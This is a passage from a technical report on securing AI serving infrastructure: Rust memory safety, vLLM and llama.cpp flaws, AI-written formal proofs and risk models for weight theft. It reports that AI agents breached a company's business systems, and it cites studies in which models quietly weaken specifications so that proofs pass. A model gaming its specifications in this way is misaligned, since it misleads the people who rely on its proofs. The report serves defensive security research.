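let word = &vocab[0];    // borrow the first word
drop(vocab);             // error: vocab is still borrowed
println!("{}", word);
```

To share the vocabulary between threads, a programmer would use a type that counts its users and frees the data only when the count reaches zero.

Rust also forbids any other reference to a value while one reference can change it. This prevents data races, because two threads can't access the same data at once if either can change it. Threads that update shared data have to use a lock or a similar mechanism.

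The compiler usually can't predict array positions, so Rust checks them at run time and stops with an error if one is out of range. With the hostile model file, the size calculation 8n still wraps around to 8 in an ordinary Rust release build, and the loader still reserves too little memory. But the copy then fails at the end of the buffer instead of overwriting the memory after it, so the attacker crashes the loader rather than taking control of the machine.

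### What unsafe code gives up

Some code can't follow these rules, such as code that calls a C library or controls a device. Rust allows such code in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer may use raw pointers but must ensure they are valid. Most of the compiler's other checks still apply. A function containing an unsafe block is sound if no caller written in safe Rust can make it cause undefined behaviour.

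Tiffany, Agvanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems* that callers can't tell whether a Rust function contains unsafe code without reading its source. They cite a study in which more than half of the 500 most-used Rust packages called unsafe code, not counting the standard library.

Even sound Rust code can break a security design. RedLeaf, a research operating system, isolates the parts of its kernel from each other by assuming that a part with a read-only reference to data can't change it. But `RefCell`, a standard Rust type, allows such changes. Tiffany and colleagues wrote a scheduler that uses `RefCell`. If the scheduler crashes just after taking a thread off the queue, RedLeaf can't undo the change, and the thread never runs again. The team confirmed similar failures in six other systems. An AI service that loads customers'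 plug-ins should therefore put them in a sandbox rather than rely on Rust's rules to isolate them.

Unsafe code can also contain ordinary memory errors. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found one in a production virtual machine monitor, the program that runs a virtual machine on the host. The monitor was written in a memory-safe language, but they explain that such programs can't avoid unsafe operations, because code that deals with hardware eventually has to use raw pointers. The flaw let a malicious guest write outside the permitted area of the host process's memory, which was enough to crash the host. The model did not manage to turn this into a working exploit. The researchers did not name the software because the flaw was still unpatched.

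### Which flaws each method removes

| Flaw | Memory-safe language | Proof of memory safety | Proof of functional correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free | Removed outside unsafe code | Removed | Removed |
| Out-of-bounds access | Becomes an error or crash | Removed | Removed |
| Data race | Removed by Rust, not by every such language | Removed if the proof covers concurrency | Removed if the proof covers concurrency |
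| Crash on unexpected input | Remains | Removed if the proof covers run-time errors | Removed if the specification forbids it |
| Wrong result or missing permission check | Remains | Remains | Removed if the specification forbids it |
| Exhausted memory or processor time | Remains | Remains | Usually remains, because few specifications limit resources |
| Wrong specification, stolen password, hardware fault | Remains | Remains | Remains |

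The first two columns need no description of what the program is for, which is why they are so much cheaper than the last.

### What Android's figures show

The best field data comes from Google's Android team, which focused on writing new code in Rust rather than replacing old code. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that in 2025 memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. The industry norm is about 70%. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025).

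Google also compared the density of memory-safety flaws. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which the team had found one such flaw:

Rust: 1 / 5 million lines = 0.2 per million lines

C and C++: about 1,000 per million lines

The flaw was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image library, and Google fixed it before release. A ratio based on a single flaw is imprecise. If such flaws occur at random, finding one is consistent with an expected number as high as 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines. Even at that rate, Rust's density would be about 900 times lower.

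The data also suggests that unsafe Rust is much less error-prone than C. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If memory-safety flaws were as common in those lines as in C and C++ code, there would be about 200 of them.

This comparison is observational, so teams may have chosen Rust for projects that were easier to get right. The figure for C and C++ is historical, and researchers have had many more years to find flaws in the older code. Google also used fuzzing, sandboxing and a hardened memory allocator, so Rust alone doesn't explain the decline since 2019. The share of memory errors is a particularly weak measure because it also falls when people find more flaws of other kinds. These biases could plausibly explain much of the measured difference, but hardly a factor of several hundred.

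None of these figures measures logic errors. The closest evidence is that Android's developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Vander Stoep compared changes from overlapping groups of developers, which makes the comparison fairer, but the projects that use Rust may still differ from those that use C++.

### Where the flaws in serving software are

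Android's results apply only to software with a similar mix of languages and flaws. vLLM and PyTorch combine Python with C++ and CUDA, while llama.cpp is mostly C and C++. NVIDIA's inference server Triton has a C++ core, and its TensorRT-LLM server combines C++ and Python. NVIDIA's Dynamo server, which coordinates inference across machines, has a Rust core with Python around it.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists 55 vLLM advisories for 2025 and 2026 up to October. The counts below group them by their descriptions, though a few would fit more than one row.

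| Type of flaw in vLLM | 2025 | 2026, to October |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors, including uninitialised memory | 1 | 5 |
| Crashes and exhausted resources | 7 | 20 |
| Loading untrusted code or pickle data | 7 | 1 |
| Authentication and network access | 2 | 4 |
| Other logic errors and information leaks | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 18 | 37 |

Only six of the 55 flaws (11%) are memory errors. Most of the others are possible in any language. In one case, 74 extra bytes in a request increased the server's memory use from about 2.3 GB to 13.6 GB. Another flaw, which NixOS lists with a severity of 9.1 out of 10, let outsiders use the service without its API key.

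Rewriting vLLM's Python in Rust would probably have prevented none of the six memory errors. Two were in GPU kernels, two involved PyTorch's handling of malformed tensors, and one was in a media library's image decoder. The sixth was in a Python file that manages the KV cache, and Python's own memory safety had not prevented it.

The two flaws in GPU kernels are the most relevant to verification because both could expose one user's data to another. In one, an integer overflow could give the last request in a batch part or all of the first user's answer. In the other, a GPU kernel that unpacks compressed GGUF weights truncated a large tensor size and filled only part of its output, leaving the previous contents of GPU memory in the rest. A proof that every access is in bounds could miss this error because the GPU kernel only stopped early, but trying to prove that the output equals a reference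 would expose it, provided the proof covered tensors that large and modelled the integers exactly.

llama.cpp shows the opposite pattern. Nine of its vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026 are all memory errors:

- Five are writes past the end of a buffer. They include the GGUF and tokenizer overflows from the section on parsers, and a flaw that OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) traces to a negative number in a request.
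- Two are uses of freed memory, in Averlon's *CVE-2026-39909* and Averlon's *CVE-2026-43631*.
- One is an out-of-bounds read, in OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* (2026).
- One is a set of missing bounds checks that let an outsider run code, in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-34159 llama.cpp* (2026).

This list is incomplete, and auditors who search for memory errors will find few errors of other kinds. Still, safe Rust would have blocked these nine or reduced them to crashes.

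PyTorch has a mix of memory errors and other flaws. Of eight bulletins from 2025 and early 2026 in Cybersecurity Help's *Known vulnerabilities in pytorch PyTorch*, four concern memory corruption or overflows, two remote code execution, and two failures to release resources properly. The number of flaws is a poor measure of danger, however. GitLab's *CVE-2025-3001* (2025) describes a memory error that requires local access to exploit, while GitLab rates a flaw in loading untrusted data at 9.8 out of 10 for severity. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM also had one of the ShadowMQ pickle flaws, which a memory-safe language does not prevent.

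### Porting half a million lines in 11 days

AI has greatly reduced the cost of rewriting old code, which is the usual objection to switching languages. Bun is a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic acquired in December 2025. Its developers had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and many of its bugs were memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to port all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and at least two checked each piece of code that another had written. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

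Bun's port from Zig to Rust relied on its test suite, which makes over a million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so the same ones could run against both versions. They missed some errors, and the port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from replacing Zig's `assert` with Rust's similar-looking `debug_assert!`. Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, but release builds of Rust omit everything inside `debug_assert!`, which in this case included a step the program needed. The bug therefore appeared only in release builds.

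In another regression, the port made an old off-by-one error reachable. Rust stopped the program, whereas Bun's usual Zig build for macOS and Linux would have written past the end of an array.

The new version of Bun fixes 128 bugs, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used it since June. Willison (2026) independently confirmed that use by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code. But much of Bun still lacks Rust's memory-safety guarantees. It depends on large C and C++ libraries, including its JavaScript engine, and about 4% of its Rust code was in unsafe blocks in July. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), generated by AI in May, counted 13,365 uses of `unsafe` and estimated that about 4,000 would have to stay.

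The audit also found supposedly safe functions that were unsound. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) gives the example of `PathString::init`, which could return a reference to freed memory even when the caller used only safe Rust. Bun's developers now run Miri, a tool that detects such errors, on a growing part of the code. However, according to Rust's documentation, Miri checks only the executions it runs and can't establish that code is sound.

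Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects that a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code can't show that a million new lines nobody has reviewed are correct. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he also argues that some of the improvements came from engineering work that would have helped the Zig version too. Kelley is not neutral, and Sumner did read much of the code, but the point about tests is sound, because passing them shows only that the two versions agree on the tested cases. The compiler's guarantee doesn't depend on the tests, but it covers only memory errors and data races, and only where the unsafe code is correct.

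A refinement proof between the old and new versions would cover the behavior that tests miss, though it would also preserve the old version's logic errors. Nobody has produced one for a port of this size. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) pursue the easier goal of testing at scale whether C programs and their Rust translations behave alike.

Other ports to Rust bring little or no gain in memory safety. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript, which is already memory-safe, to 800,000 lines of Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that this took about 14.5 weeks and 128 changes, with automated tests and human review. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork also moved from a memory-safe language, Python, according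 to *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026). Such ports may be worthwhile for other reasons, but a security budget shouldn't pay for them.

### Choosing between them

Rewriting in Rust is a better choice than full verification for C and C++ code that handles untrusted input and changes too often to keep a proof up to date. In an AI cluster, the first candidates for rewriting are model loaders, media decoders and network services. Google has replaced Chromium's parsers for PNG images, JSON and web fonts with Rust versions.

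Money for securing vLLM's Python code is better spent on limits for every request, authentication tests and a reference model of which user owns which data. Most of vLLM's recent security advisories concern problems in these areas, and neither rewriting the code in Rust nor proving it memory-safe would fix them.

Full verification is worth the effort where one mistake defeats the isolation of a whole machine and the code is small enough to specify. The core of a hypervisor and the program that releases the key to the weights qualify. So do GPU kernels that process several users' data together, since Rust on the CPU doesn't check CUDA code. Where a component is mostly safe Rust, engineers can start by proving the unsafe blocks and the functions around them sound, because the compiler already checks the rest for memory errors. Rust's ownership rules will also make it easier to prove functional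 correctness later, as they did for Atmosphere.

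## What proofs cost, and what AI-written proofs change

Porting code to Rust takes much less work with AI, and something similar is now happening to proofs. For decades, proofs took so much work that only a few small programs had them. In 2026, AI systems began writing millions of lines of proof.

### Person-years and proof lines

| Project | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of code | Work on the proof |
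|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, original proof | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 | 11 person-years |
| CompCert | About 10,000 | About 100,000 | 10 | About 6 person-years |
| SeKVM's core | 3,800 | 32,700 | 9 | 2 person-years |
| xv6, with AI agents | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 240 | 102 days |
| cJSON, with Claude | 391 | About 630,000 | 1,600 | Part of a project lasting a few weeks |

The three older proofs took between 0.5 and 1.3 person-years per thousand lines of code. The two recent proofs took far less time but are much longer relative to the size of the program. cJSON, a small library for reading JSON, has the longest proof per line of code and the weakest theorem, which is only that the program doesn't crash.

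Part of the reason is that the xv6 and cJSON proofs are about machine code. One line of C becomes several instructions, and the compiled cJSON program includes start-up code and library functions that its developers did not write. There is also little need for AI-written proofs to be short, since no person has to read them.

The length of a proof therefore no longer shows how much human work it took. The seL4 team wrote about 18,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that pace, cJSON's proof would have taken 35 person-years, so nobody would have started it. The main expense is now computing, which can be small. With one AI model, LARK's proofs about GPU kernels cost about $73 each.

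Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early version of Claude Code that could complete many complex proof steps but needed a person to manage the project. Paraskevopoulou later used Claude Opus 4.6 to prove one transformation in CertiRocq, a verified compiler for Rocq programs. Claude wrote the entire proof, about 6,000 lines, in 94.5 hours with human guidance. Experts had spent several months proving a closely related transformation, but Claude used their proof as a template, so the comparison somewhat favors the AI.

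### Why a change to the code reopens its proof

A proof covers one version of a program. When the program changes, how much of the proof still holds depends on what the other parts of the proof rely on.

Suppose a programmer speeds up `same`, the key-comparison function from the first section, by comparing eight bytes at a time. The loop needs a new invariant, but the function still meets its specification, so proofs about its callers remain valid. If the programmer instead fixes the empty-key problem by requiring both keys to be 32 bytes long, the specification changes. Every caller then needs a new proof that it passes keys of the right length.

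Invariants that cover a whole system are more expensive to change. If every operation must preserve every invariant, then

number of proof obligations = operations × invariants

A hypothetical kernel with 50 operations and seL4's 150 invariants would have 7,500 proof obligations, because each operation must be shown to preserve each invariant. A new operation adds 150 obligations, and a new invariant adds 50, one for each operation in the system. Changing an existing invariant can also break any proof that relied on it. This is why a small change to message replies in seL4 took much longer to verify than a new system call.

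Proofs about machine code break even more easily. A new compiler version can move functions and assign different registers throughout a program even when its source code hasn't changed, and the old theorem doesn't apply to the new binary.

AI agents can make these repairs without using up experts' time, but the repairs still take time. At vLLM's twenty changes a day, agents would have about 70 minutes for each. Agents could work on several repairs at once, but two changes to the same code can affect each other's proofs. For fast-moving software, verifying selected releases would be more practical than verifying every change.

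### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

By far the largest of these projects is the one in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October with the formal-methods company Theorem. It began with tests that already existed. Google's OSS-Fuzz project continuously fuzzes open-source libraries through entry points, short functions that pass arbitrary bytes to the library. A simplified one for cJSON might look like this:

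```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    cJSON *json = cJSON_ParseWithLength((const char *)data, size);
    cJSON_Delete(json);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer can try only some of the possible inputs. Claude proved a theorem about all of them up to a size limit, for 239 entry points in 123 libraries:

for every input x shorter than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally when run on x

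According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), this rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions.

The theorems are about compiled programs for RISC-V processors, so they don't depend on a compiler. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's core checker checked them. The work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total at 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines without explaining the difference. Either total is far more than people could read, so confidence in the result has to come from the checker and from the much shorter definitions that the theorems use.

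Failed proof attempts also exposed real bugs, because it's impossible to prove that a program never crashes if some input crashes it. Anthropic reports that some had gone undetected for years, even though OSS-Fuzz had been testing these libraries. Claude patched the bugs it found, so for the libraries with bugs, the guarantee applies only to the patched version.

Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the trusted definitions and the specifications of programs that Claude could not verify. The 239 entry points therefore include only the successes. Anthropic and Theorem both have a commercial interest in the result, but outsiders can check the published proofs by rerunning them in Rocq.

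The theorems have other limits:

- They cover only what each entry point calls. A library function that no fuzz test reaches could still crash.
- They assume a single thread. Servers such as vLLM use many, and a data race between two of them would be outside the model.
- They assume a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux responds to system calls. A bug in the real Linux could still break the program.
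- They apply to static programs, which contain all their libraries in one file. vLLM loads its libraries dynamically, when it starts or while it runs.

The theorems also don't require correct answers. A JSON parser that returned an empty list for every file would satisfy them.

### A proof for an x86 program

Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The 123-library study used musl, a simpler C library. A week later, the security firm Zellic released a proof for a setup closer to that of real servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean model of x86 programs running on Linux and a theorem about a complete program linked with glibc. The project had started in mid-September.

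The function `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, shows why this is harder. In musl, compiled for RISC-V, it has 14 instructions, 4 of which are branches. The version glibc selected on Zellic's machine has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, and uses AVX-512 instructions, which process many bytes at once. The proof had to cover this version because glibc calls `strcmp` before the program's own code begins. Before that point, a typical C program executes about ten times as many distinct instructions with glibc on x86 as with musl on RISC-V.

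Zellic's theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's `main` function ends in a specified way. A run may still crash during start-up, but the theorem limits what it can do before crashing, such as what it can print. The theorem also assumes that nothing outside the program interferes with it, that every request to Linux for memory succeeds, and that the program runs on the same processor model Zellic used to develop the proof. On a different processor, glibc may choose another version of `strcmp`, which the proof would also have to cover.

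This matters for AI clusters because most GPU servers use x86 processors, for which seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine offer little or nothing. But Zellic calls its release a research preview, and like the Anthropic study, the release covers only static, single-threaded programs. It shows that such a proof is possible, but it doesn't show that agents can produce one for each of 123 libraries.

### One person, five weeks, one chip

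*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports that one person using consumer AI subscriptions built a chain from application software to a chip design in five weeks. Five long-running AI agents did the work, each with its own role, such as mathematics, compiler or silicon. Hickey reviewed no proofs and wrote none of the hardware description. The chip went to a shared manufacturing run in late summer.

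The strength of the evidence varies along the chain, and Hickey states it for each link.

| Part of the chain | Size | Grade of proof claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Application and executive, which switches between tasks | 11,001 lines of Lean | Checked by Lean |
| Compiler from a small language to a small instruction set | 5,067 lines of Lean | Checked by Lean, including proofs that its control constructs behave as intended |
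| Specification to generated hardware design | About 4,200 lines of Lean for the whole silicon flow | Checked by Lean |
| Generated design to the Verilog that the chip tools read | Part of the silicon flow | Equivalence check by a solver |
| Verilog to the network of logic gates | Part of the silicon flow | Equivalence checks by a solver |
| Hardware description written by agents | 22,679 lines of Verilog | Not generated from Lean |

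Verilog is a language for describing circuits. An equivalence check uses a solver to search for an input for which two circuits give different outputs. This is a strong test, but users have to trust the solver and the program that encodes the problem for it. Hickey's three checkers, each built by a different agent, gave conflicting results twice during the project.

The version of the chip submitted on 10 August had 902 flip-flops, the circuits that store one bit each. Only 288 of them (32%), in arithmetic units and the circuits that feed them, came from the design that Lean had checked. Agents wrote the rest, including the RISC-V processor core. Hickey revised the chip before manufacture and gives no percentage for the final version. Calling the result "a verified stack from application to silicon" would therefore be misleading, and Hickey does not do so without qualification.

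The error log may be the most useful part of the paper. In two weeks of the mathematical work, the agents and the checker caught 255 design errors, including claims with the wrong scope and statements that didn't mean what they seemed to. Lean's checker rejects incorrect proofs, and none entered the record, so the errors that needed attention were in what the agents set out to prove.

Hickey, a former professor who built a proof system decades ago, warns that other people may not get the same result. Even so, the result shows how much less work proofs now take. The compiler is far simpler than CompCert, but it took one person and some agents only weeks.

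### Is specification the new bottleneck?

If proofs take little effort to produce, the hard part may be deciding what to prove. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Mike Dodds distinguishes difficult problems from expensive ones. He argues that enough money could probably produce a verified version of the GCC compiler within a year, because researchers already know how to verify a compiler, but that nobody could specify exactly what a verified web browser should do.

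Dodds thinks that most software cannot be given a precise and coherent specification. A good specification uses simple mathematics, is easy to reason about and describes a clear boundary around the system. The system's designers and users agree on it, and it changes little as the system evolves. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels can have such specifications, which explains why verified software comes in so few kinds. vLLM is poorly suited to one, because its developers would have to agree on what counts as a correct schedule when requests compete for memory, and revise that definition for many new features.

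Even where a specification is possible, Tolmach and Klaus see a problem with letting an AI agent choose it. Before anyone can verify a queue shared between threads, for example, somebody has to decide whether items must come out in order, whether memory can run out and which steps are indivisible. An agent rewarded for finishing the proof has an incentive to choose whatever makes the theorem easy to prove.

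They illustrate this with an example from FaithformBench, a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues (2026). An AI model had to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 · 5 = 45. The model declared x to be a natural number:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The powers of 3 with natural-number exponents are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. None equals 5, so the theorem's condition can never hold, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition. Lean would accept a proof of this theorem, and a reader who missed the `ℕ` would think the false claim was true. Every specially trained translation model that Cornish and colleagues tested made silent changes of this kind, and the models best at translating true statements made them most often.

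Tolmach and Klaus cite two more studies. In one, 89.5% of an agent's Lean translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In the other, AI-written specifications for Verus left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones. AI models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures, so asking a second model to review the first is not a sufficient safeguard.

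The Verus result is the most relevant to infrastructure, since the other two concern mathematics. None of the three gives an error rate for projects where experts review the specification, as they did for AlphaProof Code. But that review is substantial work, since AlphaProof Code's trusted definitions are three times as long as seL4's original C code.

Hickey's method tries to make such reviews easier. For each specification S, an agent writes a simpler statement S′, called a certificate, and Lean checks that S implies S′. For `same`, the certificate might be that two 32-byte keys that differ anywhere never count as equal. Once Lean has proved the full specification, which may be hard to read, the certificate must also be true. The reader still has to decide whether the certificate covers everything that matters. The one for `same` would not cover a danger that came from an empty key.

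Keles would go further and replace the label "formally verified" with a statement of which properties people have proved and what the proof assumes. This matters more now that AI produces so many proofs. When a team had spent years on a proof, readers used to assume it had chosen a worthwhile theorem, and other researchers examined the best-known proofs closely. Readers are unlikely to make that assumption about a proof that an agent finished overnight, and other researchers are unlikely to examine it closely.

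### Two specifications that already exist

The bottleneck is less severe for properties that need little specification. "This program never crashes" means nearly the same thing for an image decoder as for a compression library, so Anthropic and Theorem could apply it to 123 libraries without first working out what each was for. The developers' own fuzz tests supplied the entry points and any extra assertions.

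The other easy specification is "the new version does the same as the old one":

for every input x, new(x) = old(x)

Here the old program is the specification. This approach suits ports to another language, faster versions of slow code, and GPU kernels that replace a PyTorch reference. Theorem's *lf-lean* applied it to 1,276 statements from *Logical Foundations*, a Rocq textbook, which AI models translated into Lean. A tool generated the correctness specification for every translation, so nobody had to write each one by hand. The models completed 97% of the translations on their own. People spent about two days on six especially hard ones, after which the models finished the rest.

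Theorem itself estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years for the whole job. Textbook statements are tidier than production code. Real programs also interact with files, networks and clocks, so someone has to decide which differences between two versions matter.

Proving that software doesn't crash, or that it behaves like an older version, is not enough for the most sensitive parts of an AI service. A version of vLLM that sends Alice's answer to Bob can run without crashing, and if the old version had the same leak, the two could be proved equivalent. To rule out the leak, the specification must state who may see which data. Specification is probably still the main obstacle for confidentiality and access control, though it no longer is for memory errors in C libraries.

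### Irving's forecast

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving forecast verified compilers, a verified Linux and verified chips by 2027. Even if he meant by the end of 2027, only thirteen months remain, and progress on the three has been uneven.

The compiler is the most plausible candidate. CompCert and CakeML already exist, and Dodds's argument implies that a verified GCC is a question of money, and AI directly changes how much it would cost. So far, though, the compilers verified with AI are small or partial, and nobody has published a proof of a production compiler as large as LLVM. Proofs about machine code may make a verified compiler less necessary, since they show that a particular compiled program is safe whichever compiler produced it.

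A proof of Linux is much further away. Linux has 32.4 million lines of source code, about 4,900 times as many as xv6. At xv6's ratio, a full proof would need 7.8 billion lines, more than forty times the 180 million in the Anthropic study. No single machine needs all of Linux, so a proof could start with a reduced version, but even the cut-down Linux in Shi and colleagues' confidential virtual machine has a million lines. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats verifying projects of more than a million lines as a high-risk bet and recommends widely used programs under 200,000 lines as a safer one. A proof of all of Linux by 2027 looks very unlikely. Proving that a small configuration never corrupts its own memory is a more realistic goal. It would be valuable because the new proofs about ordinary programs assume that Linux works.

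For chips, the best evidence since June is Hickey's design, in which Lean had checked the source of about a third of the stored bits. A modern GPU has billions of transistors. Its maker keeps most of the design secret, so outsiders couldn't attempt such a proof, though NVIDIA could with its own engineers and agents.

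## Whether verified layers make an AI cluster more secure

A verified layer makes an AI cluster safer only if attackers have to get through it. If proofs took less work, the operator could verify more of the cluster's software, but that would not stop an employee from copying a document or a stranger from logging in with a stolen password.

### The easiest route

Attackers who want a model's weights will use any layer that gives them access. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes data centres for frontier training as an unprecedented concentration of value, because they hold weights, algorithms and training data together. It predicts attacks from nation-states and sophisticated insiders. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also warns about suppliers, and recommends that the US government map where AI data centres get their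 components and discourage them from buying Chinese ones.

Breaking out of a hypervisor is harder than getting in with an administrator's password or attacking a serving framework. The attacker has to find an unknown flaw in code that specialists have examined for years, turn it into a working exploit, and run it from a virtual machine on the right server. An administrator's password can give the same access, and using it looks like ordinary work. Most recent advisories for the serving framework vLLM concern crashes, untrusted files and authentication, problems that a verified hypervisor would not fix.

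A sceptic can argue that verifying the hypervisor adds little security if attackers have easier targets, because few would have attacked the hypervisor anyway. This argument doesn't depend on the proofs being wrong or on hypervisors already being safe.

### Four incidents at AI companies

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken Anthropic's bug-bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

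A verified hypervisor would not have protected the salary records, because they were in the systems the agents had entered. A verified access-control component such as Cedar might have limited what the third-party software could read, if somebody had written a narrow policy. The agents did not reach the weights, but the intrusion ended early, and they might have reached them in a longer one.

The same month, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, a kind of spying that software verification does not address. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026), and the engineer has pleaded not guilty.

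In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI infrastructure. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding copied text from internal documents into a notes application on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Ding had permission to read the documents, so an OS kernel that enforced permissions perfectly would have allowed this.

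The oldest case involved a bug rather than an attacker. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023) explains that ChatGPT's servers fetched user data from a cache through a pool of shared connections. Each connection returned answers in the order in which it had received the requests. With two users, the failure went as follows:

1. A server sends a request for user A's data, then cancels it before reading the answer.
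2. The answer stays on the connection, which goes back to the pool.
3. A server uses the same connection to request user B's data and reads A's answer instead.

A bug in an open-source library let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. A design model that allowed cancellations and had the invariant "every answer goes to the request that triggered it" would have revealed the bug in three steps.

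| Incident | How the data got out | Verified layer that might have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Third-party business software | Access control, with a narrow policy |
| OpenAI, 2026 (alleged) | Recording device | None |
| Google, convicted 2026 | Employee with permission to read | None |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Bug in a cache library | The library itself, or a model of its design |

None of these cases involved an OS kernel, a hypervisor or a compiler, so they show that confidential data gets out even when nobody has broken a hypervisor. They can't show how often attackers do break hypervisors, because publicly known cases are a biased sample. An attack through a hypervisor may leave no trace, and a government that had such an attack would keep it secret.

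### If any one failure is enough

An example with invented numbers shows how little a proof can achieve in this situation. Suppose an attacker can try three ordinary routes in a year. Stolen credentials work with probability 0.3, a flaw in the serving framework with 0.3, and a compromised supplier with 0.2. A fourth route goes through the hypervisor, the boundary that the operator might verify, and works with probability 0.2. If the routes are independent and any one of them is enough, then

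risk = 1 − (0.7 · 0.7 · 0.8 · 0.8) ≈ 0.69

A perfect boundary removes the last factor:

risk = 1 − (0.7 · 0.7 · 0.8) ≈ 0.61

The proof removes about a ninth of the risk. Halving the risk from stolen credentials, perhaps by replacing passwords with hardware keys, would help almost as much, bringing the total risk to 0.62. If the attacker has time for only one attempt, they will pick a route that works with probability 0.3, so perfecting the boundary would not lower the risk.

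The proof could even make the cluster less secure if it made people complacent. In June 2026, RAND, an American research organisation, published a survey on formal methods for AI infrastructure. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a discussion page about the survey, describes it as examining whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. A user posted a statement there for debate that AI systems may be too complex for formal methods, leading to "false security and complacency among developers". This is one user's opinion, not a finding of the survey. In the example, if the operator relaxed after verifying the boundary, and the chance of a successful attack with stolen credentials rose from 0.3 to 0.44, the total would be back at 0.69.

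Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who seem to have had similar priorities. Their six most cost-effective measures include no proofs. They are a shared library of security resources, standards for testing by simulated attackers, incident response plans, a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, an analysis of how AI systems might attack their own hosts, and better sharing of information about attacks.

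### If everything has to cross the boundary

The calculation changes if the operator moves the weights behind a boundary that an attacker who has succeeded by any ordinary route must still cross to take them out. The boundary must also have a permitted channel for the model's answers. Suppose an attacker can extract the weights through this channel with probability 0.05, whether or not any other route works.

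The chance that at least one ordinary route works is still 0.61, and the boundary still fails with probability 0.2, so

risk = 1 − (1 − 0.61 · 0.2) · (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.17

With a perfect boundary, only the permitted channel remains, and the risk is 0.05. The same proof now removes about 70% of the risk instead of 11%.

Rearranging the cluster around an ordinary, unverified boundary provides most of the improvement, cutting the risk from 0.69 to 0.17. Verifying the boundary then cuts it to 0.05. An operator who can afford only one of these should choose the rearrangement.

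The example's main weakness is that it assumes independence. If a stolen login lets an attacker both enter the cluster and change the boundary's settings, the attacker doesn't need a flaw in the boundary. The key service in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design has this problem when it runs in an ordinary cloud account. The table includes this case and one in which attackers get better at finding flaws in unverified boundaries.

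| Arrangement | Risk with an ordinary boundary | Risk with a perfect boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Any one failure is enough | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Everything must cross the boundary | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Same, but stolen credentials can open the boundary | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Same as the second row, but the ordinary boundary fails with probability 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

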